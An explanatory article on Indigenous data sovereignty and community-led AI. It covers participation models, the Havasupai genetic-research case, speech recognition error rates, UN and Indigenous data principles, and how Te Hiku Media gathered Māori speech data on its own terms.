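# Community-led data gathering and co-created AI with Indigenous peoples: how it works and where it falls short

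## What are community-led and co-created AI projects?

In a community-led AI project, the people who supply the data also make the decisions about the system, while in a co-created project they share those decisions with an outside partner. Indigenous peoples have set up a number of these projects, mostly to build tools for their own languages. One of the best known belongs to Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Aotearoa New Zealand that trained its own speech recognition software on recordings from its community.

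No body in the United Nations system has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". According to the United Nations' *Who are indigenous peoples?*, a factsheet from its Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, the UN instead uses a list of features that includes continuity with the societies that existed before colonists or settlers came, a strong link to territory, a distinct language and culture, and a non-dominant position in the wider society. The basic criterion is self-identification, meaning that a person identifies as Indigenous and the community accepts that person as a member. The Māori, the Inuit, the Saami, the Maya and the Lakota are all Indigenous in this sense. The United Nations' *Honouring Indigenous Midwives*, a page for the 2026 international day of Indigenous peoples, puts the number of Indigenous people at 476 million, spread over 90 countries. Fewer than 6 in every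 100 people are Indigenous, yet among the very poorest the share is at least 15 in 100. Indigenous peoples also speak the great majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

Control over data matters so much in these projects because developers build AI systems from examples, called training data, rather than by writing out rules for tasks such as recognising speech or translating a sentence. A program adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a model until the model's output for each example is close to the right answer. For speech recognition, each example pairs a recording of someone speaking with a written transcript. After enough pairs, the model can transcribe new recordings, provided they resemble the ones it was trained on.

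Whoever holds the training examples can therefore decide whether a model for the language exists at all, whose accent and spelling it treats as correct, who may use it and at what price. When the language-learning company Duolingo looked for Māori speech data, Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media objected that the language would come back as a paid service from "the very people that beat that language out of our mouths", as the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports.

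### Who decides

Developers describe very different projects as "participatory" or "community-based". A ladder from city planning helps to tell them apart. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) looked at American urban renewal and poverty relief programmes that promised to involve residents, and ranked types of participation on eight rungs by how much power residents had over the outcome. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation at all, since officials use them to "educate" or "cure" people. Arnstein calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents gain power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they can negotiate and make trade-offs. At the top two, delegated power and citizen control, they hold most of the decision-making seats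 or run the programme themselves.

Consultation, in AI as in planning, means asking a community for its views while the outside partner keeps the decision. Arnstein names attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings as its usual methods. She describes a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials told 300 residents that their presence was an example of "participation in planning", then asked them to vote on a proposal they had no part in drawing up. A more recent example is the survey in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), which gathered people's priorities and worries in more than 800 responses from 35 of Indonesia's 38 provinces. Answering a questionnaire, however, gives people no vote on what developers build.

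In a co-created project, an outside partner and an Indigenous community share specified decisions, not only labour or advice. Arnstein calls this "partnership". One example is a project on Tsuut'ina, the language of a First Nation in Alberta, Canada. According to *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026), outsiders started the project, but the two sides shared its design, its daily running and the control of its data.

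A community-led project goes further by having an Indigenous body set the purpose, hold the data and decide on release, whoever writes the code. One example is Vavanagi, a platform where speakers of Hula, a Papua New Guinea language with about 10,000 speakers, translate sentences and record their voices under rules the community made. The community has not yet trained a model on the collection. The project's team placed Vavanagi at the top of a scale that the team itself had devised.

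That scale is still useful because it splits "who decides" into four questions: who started the project, who shaped its goals and methods, who leads the daily work, and who owns and controls the data. The answers can differ within a single project. In one project on the Meher and Woirata languages, community members ran the daily work, outsiders designed the project, and the two sides shared control of the data. Olewale and colleagues rate it three out of five, below the Tsuut'ina work, where the community did a smaller share of the daily work but had more say over the design.

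Paying community members does not by itself make a project community-led or co-created. Arnstein observed that officials could hire poor residents at any of the eight rungs of her ladder of participation, sometimes for their skills and sometimes to keep them quiet. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, partly from recordings by native speakers whom local organisations recruited and paid. Meta also let anyone download and adapt the models. These are real benefits, and better terms than many communities have had. But paid recording is labour, and Meta designed and released the models, so the project as a whole was not community-led or, on this evidence, co-created.

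Power is also shared unevenly across the stages of a single project. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects from around the world. It includes only those with a documented way for affected people to influence decisions. Even in these projects, people took part most often in framing the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing and training the model. *The Right to AI* (2025), which applies Arnstein's ladder of participation to AI, rates ordinary practice lower, at informing or consultation at best.

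### Why communities ask for control

Outsiders have long collected information about Indigenous peoples and used it for their own purposes. Tahu Kukutai, a co-founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, traces the demand for control to the first colonial censuses in New Zealand, when the British counted tribes to track how well assimilation was working. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), a review of ten years of work on languages with little digital data, calls the traditional ways of gathering data in these languages "largely extractive" because speakers do intensive labelling work and get little recognition, money or say over the models. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, warns that without community control, researchers and companies can train AI on cultural material and give nothing back.

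The clearest example of the mechanism does not involve computers. The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, had worked with them since 1963 and had their trust. In 1989 a tribe member asked him to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but did not rule it out. Almost immediately, Markow prepared an application for a schizophrenia grant, which succeeded. This account comes from *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), in which the Arizona Court of Appeals took most of its facts from an independent investigator's report and, as the rules require at that stage of a lawsuit, read them in the light most favourable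 to the tribe.

Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers drew blood from more than 200 Havasupai. In November 1991 Markow reported that the members' genes varied too little to support a genetic explanation for diabetes. Researchers at Arizona State, the University of Arizona and elsewhere kept using the samples for years afterwards, in at least four doctoral dissertations and several papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The Havasupai believe that they originated in the Grand Canyon, so the migration papers used the tribe's own blood to contradict its account of its origins. Martin learned of the continuing work in 2002 and told the tribal council in March 2003. Two months later the council banished Arizona State and its staff from the reservation.

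Sterling (2011), in *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*, reports that about 100 members signed a form whose stated purpose was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". This wording was broad enough to include schizophrenia, so the form arguably allowed the later work. Most of the signers had not finished high school, English was a second language for many, and all of them believed they were giving blood for diabetes research. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, a later comparison of such cases, adds that the tribal council had authorised a study of diabetes in May 1990 and that the researchers mentioned only diabetes when they spoke to members, so neither the council's decision nor those conversations allowed the later work.

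The courts never resolved the point. A trial judge dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs' notices had not explained how they calculated the sums they demanded. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in November 2008, and the parties settled before any trial. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports a settlement of $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, agreed on 20 April 2010. The joint statement of the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) records a formal apology, the return of the blood samples, scholarships, and a promise to seek outside money together for a clinic and a high school. Sterling thinks that clear documents, patient explanation and a new request for consent before each study would have prevented the dispute. Sterling is probably right about the consent form, but these steps would still have left the university in control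 of the samples.

Like those blood samples, recordings of speech remain useful long after the purpose people gave them for has ended, and the holder can put them to a new use without asking anyone. This is why communities so often ask to hold the data themselves rather than settle for a better consent form.

### Speech technology and its error rate

Automatic speech recognition and text-to-speech come up repeatedly in these projects. Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts this task among the earliest goals of computer language processing. Text-to-speech produces a spoken voice from writing.

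The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. An evaluator lines up the software's transcript with a correct one made by a person and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and added words (insertions).

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

If a speaker says "the canoe left the harbour at dawn" and the software writes "the canoe left a harbour dawn today", it has replaced "the" with "a", dropped "at" and added "today". Three errors in a seven-word sentence give a word error rate of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The rate can pass 100 per cent because the software can add any number of words. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) tested Whisper, a widely used system from OpenAI, on Bambara, a major language of Mali that OpenAI had not trained it on.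 Every version scored between 107 and 123 per cent, worse than the 100 per cent an empty transcript would score.

A model with a high word error rate can still get most letters right, as a study of Baniwa, an Indigenous language of the north-western Amazon, shows. In *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa*, Duart, Fonseca and Chacón (2026) fine-tuned a ready-made Whisper model, meaning they continued its training on new examples. They used 1,373 short recordings from a dictionary project, 32 minutes in all. Whisper has no setting for Baniwa, so they used the one for Spanish. The best word error rate was 37.5 per cent, but the character error rate, which applies the same formula to single letters, was 7.45 per cent. The two rates differ so much because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error, and Baniwa spelling marks long vowels by doubling them, a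 distinction that is easy to miss. An archivist who can correct a letter here and there may find the model more useful than its word error rate suggests.

The result is also less impressive because the recordings last 1.4 seconds on average and are mostly single words spoken on request, which is much easier than conversation. The team measured the rate on about 70 clips, roughly 5 per cent of the recordings, so a few words either way would move it by several points.

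A low average error rate can also hide mistakes in the speech a community cares about. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) ran Whisper on interviews that mixed English with Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo Māori, the Māori language. The best version had a word error rate of 12.1 per cent, good enough for a first draft. But some versions did badly at both detecting and transcribing the passages that were not in English, and in one Taishanese passage the software produced words nobody had spoken.

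### Why most cases concern language

Most of the well-documented projects concern language, and the first reason is that recordings are scarce. For many of the least-served languages only a handful exist, according to Keren and colleagues, and making more means finding speakers, agreeing on a spelling and recording in places with poor infrastructure. Researchers have had little incentive to do this, because an improvement in a small language barely changes the scores the field uses to judge progress. A community that wanted speech recognition therefore often had to start the work itself. It also had the speakers, whom laboratories could not easily recruit.

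General systems have served these languages badly or not at all, as the Bambara and Baniwa studies show, but coverage is growing. More than 500 of the languages in Meta's release had never had speech recognition before, and its developers built one version that can pick up a new language from a few example recordings, though with weaker results than full training gives. Keren and colleagues also make an argument that advocates of community control need to answer. They argue that when researchers stay away for fear of exploiting a community, its archives remain unsearchable and its younger speakers have tools that work only in a dominant language, which speeds the loss of their own. They propose partnership with communities and open release of the models. However, open release lets anyone use a model, so it does not let a community decide who uses its language data.

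Communities want to decide for themselves in large part because of what language means to people who nearly lost it. New Zealand made English the only language of instruction for Māori children in 1867, and schools shamed and beat pupils who spoke te reo Māori. According to the Pulitzer Center, the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90 to 12 per cent within a generation after Māori families moved to the cities in the twentieth century. Many Māori told the Center's reporter that they identify themselves partly by whether their parents or grandparents spoke the language. Michael Running Wolf, an Indigenous technologist who works on speech recognition for the Makah of the Pacific Northwest coast, describes language as "how we think and how we express ourselves".

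Language projects may also be easier to find. They produce a corpus and an error rate, which academics can publish and compare, and much of the record consists of such papers. Mushkani compiled the atlas mainly from English- and German-language web sources and left out projects without public documentation, so it would not include a tool that a tribe built for its own members and never publicized.

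## What do self-determination and shared decision-making require?

Indigenous peoples who ask for control over data and AI appeal mainly to self-determination, the right of a people to choose its political status and pursue its own economic, social and cultural development. The UN General Assembly recognised that right for Indigenous peoples in article 3 of its 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Indigenous organisations have since written their own principles for data. Few of these texts have legal force, but together they set out fairly precisely who should decide what.

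### The UN Declaration and its legal force

Several articles of the Declaration turn self-determination into rules for making decisions. Under article 18, Indigenous peoples are entitled to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Under article 19, governments must consult Indigenous peoples' own institutions in good faith "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32 places the same duty on governments before they approve projects that affect Indigenous lands and resources. It mentions minerals and water, but is worded broadly enough to cover data centres.

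Article 31 comes closest to covering training data. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), the station's account of its own work, quotes it at length. The article gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, along with their intellectual property in them. Its examples include genetic resources, oral traditions and literatures. It clearly covers a recording of an elder telling a traditional story, but less clearly an ordinary conversation in the same language, which may be just as useful for training a model.

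A right to control data is therefore an inference from the Declaration. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, whose independent experts advise the Human Rights Council, finds the right "implied" in 13 articles, including all five above. The experts define Indigenous data broadly, as information in any format that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them. They concede that these rights cannot apply uniformly to every kind of data and every holder, since a census differs from a supermarket's loyalty scheme.

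Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that people give without pressure, in advance, with full information and the power to say no. For an AI project, "prior" means before anyone records or copies the material. Full information is harder to provide, because a recording made for a dictionary can later train a synthetic voice that nobody had planned. An opinion article in the magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026) therefore calls for consent throughout a system's design, deployment, evaluation and revision, which means going back to the community when the use changes.

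The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty would. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States all voted against it in 2007 and endorsed it later. When it endorsed the Declaration in 2010, the United States said it understood the consent provisions to call for "meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily the agreement of those leaders". Those who take the word "consent" at face value reply that a people can consent only if it is also able to refuse.

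Some countries have given the Declaration more weight. The Implementation Project, which supports Tribal Nations at the UN, notes that Canada passed a law in 2021 requiring the government to bring federal laws into line with it and report to Parliament every year. The Expert Mechanism found that many other states had not yet written free, prior and informed consent into their laws. The Declaration's duties also fall mainly on governments, so it does not directly bind a company that copies a language archive from the web. A 2024 World Intellectual Property Organization treaty would create binding duties, but it does not govern the training of AI models. It would require patent applicants to disclose the source of the genetic resources or related traditional knowledge behind an invention. By July 2026, 44 countries had signed the treaty and four had ratified it.

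### Principles that Indigenous organisations wrote

In the late 1990s, First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) while running their own health survey. Ownership means that a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research and data management that affects the community. Access means that members can reach data about themselves no matter who holds them, and that the community decides who else can. Possession means physical custody of the data, which the other three principles depend on in practice. Researchers could keep using the Havasupai blood samples for years because the samples were in university laboratories.

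First Nations apply OCAP, which is not a statute, through research agreements and contracts, and partners accept it because they need the community's cooperation. Canada's three federal research funding agencies add some pressure through their ethics policy. It requires researchers to seek engagement with an Indigenous community whose welfare a study is likely to affect, though engagement is a weaker requirement than ownership or possession.

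The CARE principles apply to Indigenous peoples everywhere. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous data experts from several countries, published them in 2019:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples should govern the data and be able to use them to govern themselves.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data should show how they support Indigenous peoples, for example by building skills.
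- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first, including in later uses of the data.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) presents CARE as a minimum standard for both old and new data, and asks institutions to put a community's own rules first where they exist. CARE is voluntary, and its influence comes from the universities, governments and other organisations that have adopted it.

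Te Hiku Media reports six aims in the charter of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network: asserting Māori rights in data, safeguarding the data, requiring that the data be of good quality, advocating Māori involvement in governing data repositories, supporting Māori data infrastructure, and supporting sustainable Māori digital businesses. The network's later principles, from 2018, go further than involvement in governance and claim an inherent Māori right to control Māori data.

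Neither text is binding by itself. Māori advocates link both to Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, and argue that data are a *taonga*, a treasured possession that the Crown must protect. New Zealand courts enforce the treaty mainly where Parliament has written it into an Act. Māori experts designed the Māori Data Governance Model for the public service. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, said in a submission to the Expert Mechanism that government had made only limited use of the model by 2025.

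An outside partner can follow these rules but cannot exercise the right they are based on. The Expert Mechanism distinguishes Indigenous data sovereignty, which only Indigenous peoples can exercise, from Indigenous data governance, the policies and procedures that a ministry, company or university can also adopt. A university that stores recordings under a community's rules practises good governance, but that alone does not make its project community-led.

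### Individual consent and collective authority

Research ethics and data protection law mostly protect individuals. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the person identified by the data gives or refuses consent, and the regulation stops applying once nobody can link the data to a person. In the United States, the federal rules for research on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, require consent from each participant. Under the same rules, ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among its risks. A commentary included in the Native Nations Institute's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)*, a University of Arizona resource collection, argues that the Common Rule needs revision for machine learning on Indigenous health data because it gives too little weight to collective harm.

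A study of San genomes shows that researchers can have individuals' consent without their community's. In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of four San elders from hunter-gatherer communities in Namibia. The researchers had recorded each elder's consent on video, and ethics committees had approved the work. San organisations still objected, because nobody had asked them and because they considered some of the published material private and insulting. The study's conclusions concerned all San, not only the four elders. In 2017 San groups in South Africa issued their own code of research ethics, which requires researchers to go through the community's approval process.

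Speech data can cause the same problem. Suppose 300 speakers of a small language each accept an app's terms and record a hundred sentences. All of them have agreed, but together they have given the app's owner enough to build a synthetic voice or a translation service for the whole language, including for people who would have refused. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026), a statement to a UN meeting that July, argues that people cannot give free, prior and informed consent by "clicking a box" on terms they may not have read, and that decisions about collective knowledge should be made under customary law and through collective procedures.

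Collective authority can restrict individuals. A singer may want to publish recordings of her own voice, for example, and her council may veto this to keep them private. The Expert Mechanism asks data holders to respect both individual and collective consent. If both are necessary, either the speaker or the people can block a recording. This rule protects against the San case, but it requires a body that can speak for the people, which some communities lack or dispute.

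### CARE, FAIR and the case for openness

CARE was partly a response to the FAIR principles for scientific data, which Wilkinson and colleagues published in 2016. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The principles are meant to stop data from losing their value when a project ends and nobody can find the files, open them or combine them with others. The remedies are technical: permanent identifiers, good descriptions and standard formats. FAIR requires clear conditions of access, as Brown, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, but it does not require open data. An archive that requires a tribe's permission to enter can satisfy FAIR if its catalogue shows what it holds and whom to ask.

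Findable data are also easier for a community to control. According to Brown and colleagues, New Zealand's universities have no internal way to track the Māori research data they hold, so they do not know what they have or how much. An iwi, or Māori tribe, cannot set terms for recordings it does not know exist.

There are further arguments for openness. Researchers who can reuse a collection need not record the same few elders again, which matters because some communities are tired of being studied. The Expert Mechanism reports "research fatigue" among Inuit in Greenland who have seen little improvement in return. Others can check a claim about a language or a disease only if they can examine the data. Open collections also let speakers of a small language benefit from work they could not pay for. Secrecy can harm communities too. Te Hiku Media acknowledges that people who fear exploitation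 sometimes withhold knowledge even from their own members, which stops it from passing between generations. About 84 per cent of the members of the station's iwi live outside their home region in the Far North, so an archive they could consult only in person would be of little use to most of them.

But the qualities that make data FAIR also make them easy to use for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted both machines and people to be able to find and reuse data, and a developer needs a clean, well-described set of recordings to train a speech model. The description can also state a community's conditions, and the new IEEE 2890-2025 standard covers the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, but a developer can ignore a label. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance therefore wants institutions to apply CARE first, by settling who has authority over the data before they improve access. This order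 preserves most of the benefits of FAIR, though it slows reuse and leaves some data permanently closed.

### Seven decisions about a model

An institution can endorse all these principles and still keep every important decision to itself, so it helps to ask who can make each decision and who can block it. For a speech recognition model, seven decisions matter most.

| Decision | Consultation | Co-creation | Community leadership |
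|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The partner chooses the product and invites comments | Both sides agree the purpose in writing, and neither can change it alone | An Indigenous body chooses the purpose and hires outside help if it wants to |
| What people record | The partner sets the topics and asks what is sensitive | A joint group approves the topics, and the community can exclude material | The community decides, and may leave some knowledge unrecorded |
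| Who labels | The partner hires transcribers and may ask for suggestions | Both sides choose and train the transcribers | The community appoints people it regards as knowing the language |
| What counts as correct | The partner picks the spelling and the test, then shows speakers the results | Both sides agree on spelling, dialects and test recordings before training | The community's speakers write the test and judge the results |
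| Who may use the model | The partner hears objections and then sets the terms | An agreed list names the uses, and any other use needs approval from both sides | The community grants or refuses each use |
| Who receives payment | The partner sets a fee for recordings | An agreement divides the budget and any later income | The community holds the budget and pays the developers |
| When to withdraw it | The partner decides, perhaps after complaints | Either side can withdraw it on grounds agreed in advance | The community can withdraw it whenever it chooses |

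Some of these decisions look purely technical, but the choice of categories can determine who owns land. According to a submission cited by the Expert Mechanism, India's programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi (Indigenous) communities because it failed to account for their collective ownership. Labelling can affect a language in a similar way. If a transcriber writes every speaker's words in one dialect's spelling, the model learns to turn the other dialects into that one, and a test in the same spelling gives the model a higher score for doing so.

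Communities and developers need to agree on how withdrawal will work before training starts, because deleting a recording from a server does not remove what a model has learned from it. To be sure of removing its influence, the developer has to retrain the model without the recording, which costs money and may make the model worse. No one can recall copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Agreeing to release a model openly is therefore close to agreeing never to withdraw it, even if the consent form allows withdrawal. This is one reason some communities prefer restrictive licences.

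Partners who mean to share power can still end up only consulting the community if they meet with it just once, at the start. Brown and colleagues describe engagement as a continuing partnership that shapes the research questions, how data is handled and how results are interpreted.

### What the Alliance and UN bodies asked for in 2025 and 2026

Two UN advisory bodies made recommendations on AI in 2025. In May, the Expert Mechanism urged states and companies to recognise Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over their data and to apply Indigenous frameworks where these exist, with CARE as the baseline elsewhere. It asked them to obtain free, prior and informed consent in AI work and encouraged them to invest in Indigenous-led AI. It also asked states to pass specific laws on Indigenous data sovereignty and to hold AI producers and users to account when they violate intellectual property rights.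 The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues made a narrower recommendation. UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI* reports that the Forum called for the meaningful inclusion of Indigenous peoples in the development, governance and application of AI.

In July 2026 the Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI in Geneva, where speakers made several demands, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway asked for a place for the Sámi in the country's national AI programme, so that new language models reflect their lives, and for support for Indigenous centres of expertise. She also said that data centres and related mining already threaten Sámi land. A legal scholar from Russia called for a way to file complaints when AI violates Indigenous rights. Australia, which had voted against the Declaration in 2007, said that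 Indigenous data sovereignty must be central to AI that respects human rights. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus asked for secure funding for digital infrastructure under Indigenous control, since many communities in Asia lack reliable internet.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's own communiqué on AI calls for Indigenous leadership, transparency, ethical safeguards and impact assessment, according to *Indigenous AI*, a University of Waikato reading list. The Alliance then decided it needed more detailed rules. About 60 people from 11 countries met in Texcoco, Mexico, in February 2026 and spent the last day on a new communiqué with specific guidelines for applying Indigenous data sovereignty to AI. *Global Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence gathering* (2026), an account from Whakauae, a Māori research centre whose researcher took part, said at the end of April that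 the new communiqué would appear within months.

First Nations in Canada have used OCAP to make demands of their government. The Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for strict regulations requiring AI developers to disclose how they build and run their systems and guaranteeing compensation. It also orders a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026.

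Most of these requests concern who should take part and on what terms. The UN bodies involved only advise the Human Rights Council or the Economic and Social Council, so they cannot compel a government or a company to act. Funding is also short. Animikii, an Indigenous technology company, reports that the fund that pays for Indigenous delegates to attend the UN meetings has eight donor countries and a budget below $2 million.

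### When the principles conflict

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance ranks a community's own rules above CARE, and CARE above FAIR, so a project can tell which to follow when they conflict. If a funder demands open data and a tribe's code forbids it, the tribe's code comes first under this ranking, though the project may still lose its grant.

The rules help less when two principles within one framework conflict, as collective benefit and authority to control often do. Norway does not break down its statistics by ethnicity, partly out of concern for privacy and partly because such data was misused in the past. The policy prevents some harm, but it also leaves the Sámi without the figures they would need to show, for instance, that a health service is failing them. CARE does not rank protection above benefit in a case like this, but it does indicate that the Sámi, rather than the statistics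 office, should weigh the two.

That answer rules out a common argument from outsiders, that a project useful enough to a community doesn't need its consent. It still leaves the community with a hard choice, though better design can sometimes make it easier. Te Hiku Media wanted its scattered members to hear the language of home without giving up control of the recordings, so in 2014 it launched its own online platform for them. This gave the station both control and wider access, but it required staff, money and technical skill.

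Insisting on possession can also keep a community from benefiting from its data. A community without servers, or even reliable electricity, cannot safely keep its own data, and if it waits until it can, its speakers go without useful tools. The Assembly of First Nations supports regional information governance centres, which could hold data for communities that cannot do so alone. This is a compromise on OCAP, because the community no longer holds the data, but they stay under First Nations control.

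Te Mana Raraunga's 2018 principles address the relationship between individuals and groups more directly. They call for a balance between the two and state that collective Māori rights will prevail in some contexts. They do not list those contexts, so the singer who wants to publish her own recordings cannot tell from the principles whether she may.

Co-created projects also need a rule for deadlock, because neither CARE nor OCAP covers what happens when the two parties who share a decision cannot agree. Under free, prior and informed consent, the recording, training or new use does not go ahead unless the community says yes. This default protects the community from its partner, but if the last fluent speakers are in their eighties, a three-year dispute over the terms may leave nobody to record. Partners therefore do better to agree at the outset on who will break a tie and how quickly.

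## How does a community gather training data on its own terms?

Te Hiku Media settled who had authority over its recordings years before anyone trained a model on them. The station began on 10 December 1990 in Kaitaia, a poor rural town in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs jointly to five iwi: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. The government had made te reo Māori an official language in 1987 and began to fund iwi radio in 1990.

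From the start, the station's staff recorded fluent speakers and kept the tapes. On one programme, *Te Hāora o te Reo*, Cissy Midtgard interviewed elders from across the region on varied topics so that listeners could hear the Māori of their own district. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, staff also took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to the openings of ancestral houses and to meetings about founding Māori-language schools. They weren't gathering training data, but the recordings contain hours of fluent people talking at length, which speech developers rarely get. One of the speakers is Raiha Moeroa, born in the late nineteenth century, whose grandson Peter-Lucas Jones now runs the station.

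Estimates of the archive's size differ. In *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, Lee puts the recordings of native speakers at about 1,000 hours. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, counts 3,500 hours, with some words and phrases already labelled.

### The elders' meeting of 2013

On 30 May 2013 the station met elders and other native speakers at Mahimaru Marae, a meeting ground of Ngāi Takoto. The meeting passed two resolutions, which the station turned into a vision of a living language passed from one generation to the next and a mission to nurture and spread the Māori unique to the Far North. The elders also agreed that the station should put its stories online for community members instead of leaving them "on cassettes in boxes", as its chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, told Lee.

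The cheapest way to do that was to upload everything to YouTube or Facebook. Jones and Mahelona refused because the platforms' terms would have given the companies rights over the material. Google's terms, for instance, let the company make derivative works from uploads, which the station's staff thought might include training its commercial AI. So Mahelona, who has an engineering background, led work on the station's own platform, which launched in 2014.

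The 2013 decision covered putting stories online but not speech recognition, which the station took up only in 2016. Before collecting any speech for training, staff therefore went back to the elders, explained their plans and asked for their support. But the elders could not speak for everyone recorded on the old tapes, some of whom were long dead.

### Reading aloud instead of transcribing

In 2016 Jones began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties. He wanted each video to have a transcript so that learners could point at a word or expression and see its meaning. By 2017 the station had also digitised thousands of hours of old audio. All these recordings needed transcripts, but few people knew the language well enough to write them by ear.

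Software could do the transcribing, but only after learning from a large amount of speech that people had already transcribed. Building it would therefore require the experts the station was short of. According to the Pulitzer Center, Jones, Mahelona and their colleague Suzanne Duncan got around this by reversing the task. The station would write sentences first and ask people to read them, so each recording would come with a transcript. Many beginners and intermediate learners could read te reo Māori aloud, even if they could not reliably transcribe a recording of an elder. The team chose sentences that covered the full range of sounds in the language.

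The station began by recording elders reading aloud. Mahelona told Lee that this was because the project needed their support and the software would have to transcribe speech like theirs. But elders coming in one at a time could not supply enough recordings, and the model also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. In 2018, with a grant from the government's Ka Hao Fund, the station opened the work to the public through a web campaign called Kōrero Māori.

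A few days after the recording campaign launched on Facebook, the Northern Advocate, a local newspaper, reported 400 new users and one hour of recordings. Mahelona thought the model needed about 200 hours. The team contacted every Māori community group it could find, including *kapa haka* (performing arts) troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, more than 2,500 people recorded over 200,000 phrases, about 300 hours of speech.

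The individual contributions were small:

- 200,000 phrases / 2,500 people = 80 phrases each
- 300 hours × 60 / 2,500 people = about 7 minutes each
- 300 hours × 3,600 / 200,000 phrases = about 5.4 seconds per phrase

These are averages, and the contest rewarded enthusiasts. One educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases, fifty times the average and roughly six hours of speech. A few dozen contributors like her would mean that the typical reader recorded far fewer than 80 phrases. Even so, the spread of voices is valuable. Twenty-five people reading for twelve hours each would also produce 300 hours, but a model trained on only 25 voices would probably struggle with other speakers.

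Komene told the Pulitzer Center that people gave their voices because of the station's promise: "We look after it, but you still own your audio." Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who later joined the project, thought that only a Māori organisation could have done it. Both had reasons to think well of the station, but their explanation is plausible. Te Hiku had broadcast in te reo Māori for 28 years, its listeners' own iwi owned it, and many contributors could have known someone in its archive. A company with the same app and prize would have had none of these advantages. But trust probably wasn't enough, because the station was just as trusted during the slow first days, and the hours of audio seem to have come once it recruited whole groups and had them compete.

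Few peoples have enough speakers to repeat the campaign. The Makah language had around a dozen when the Pulitzer Center's reporter wrote about it in 2022. Twelve people would each have to record 25 hours to match the Kōrero Māori total.

### How specialists check the recordings

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station checks recordings before using them to build a model. Two or three data and language specialists transcribe the audio, review it and confirm that it is suitable before it enters the training, validation or test set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model, and they keep the test set apart to measure the result on speech that was not used to develop it. The checks matter because the model learns from any mistakes in the training set, and mistakes in the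 test set can make it look better or worse than it is.

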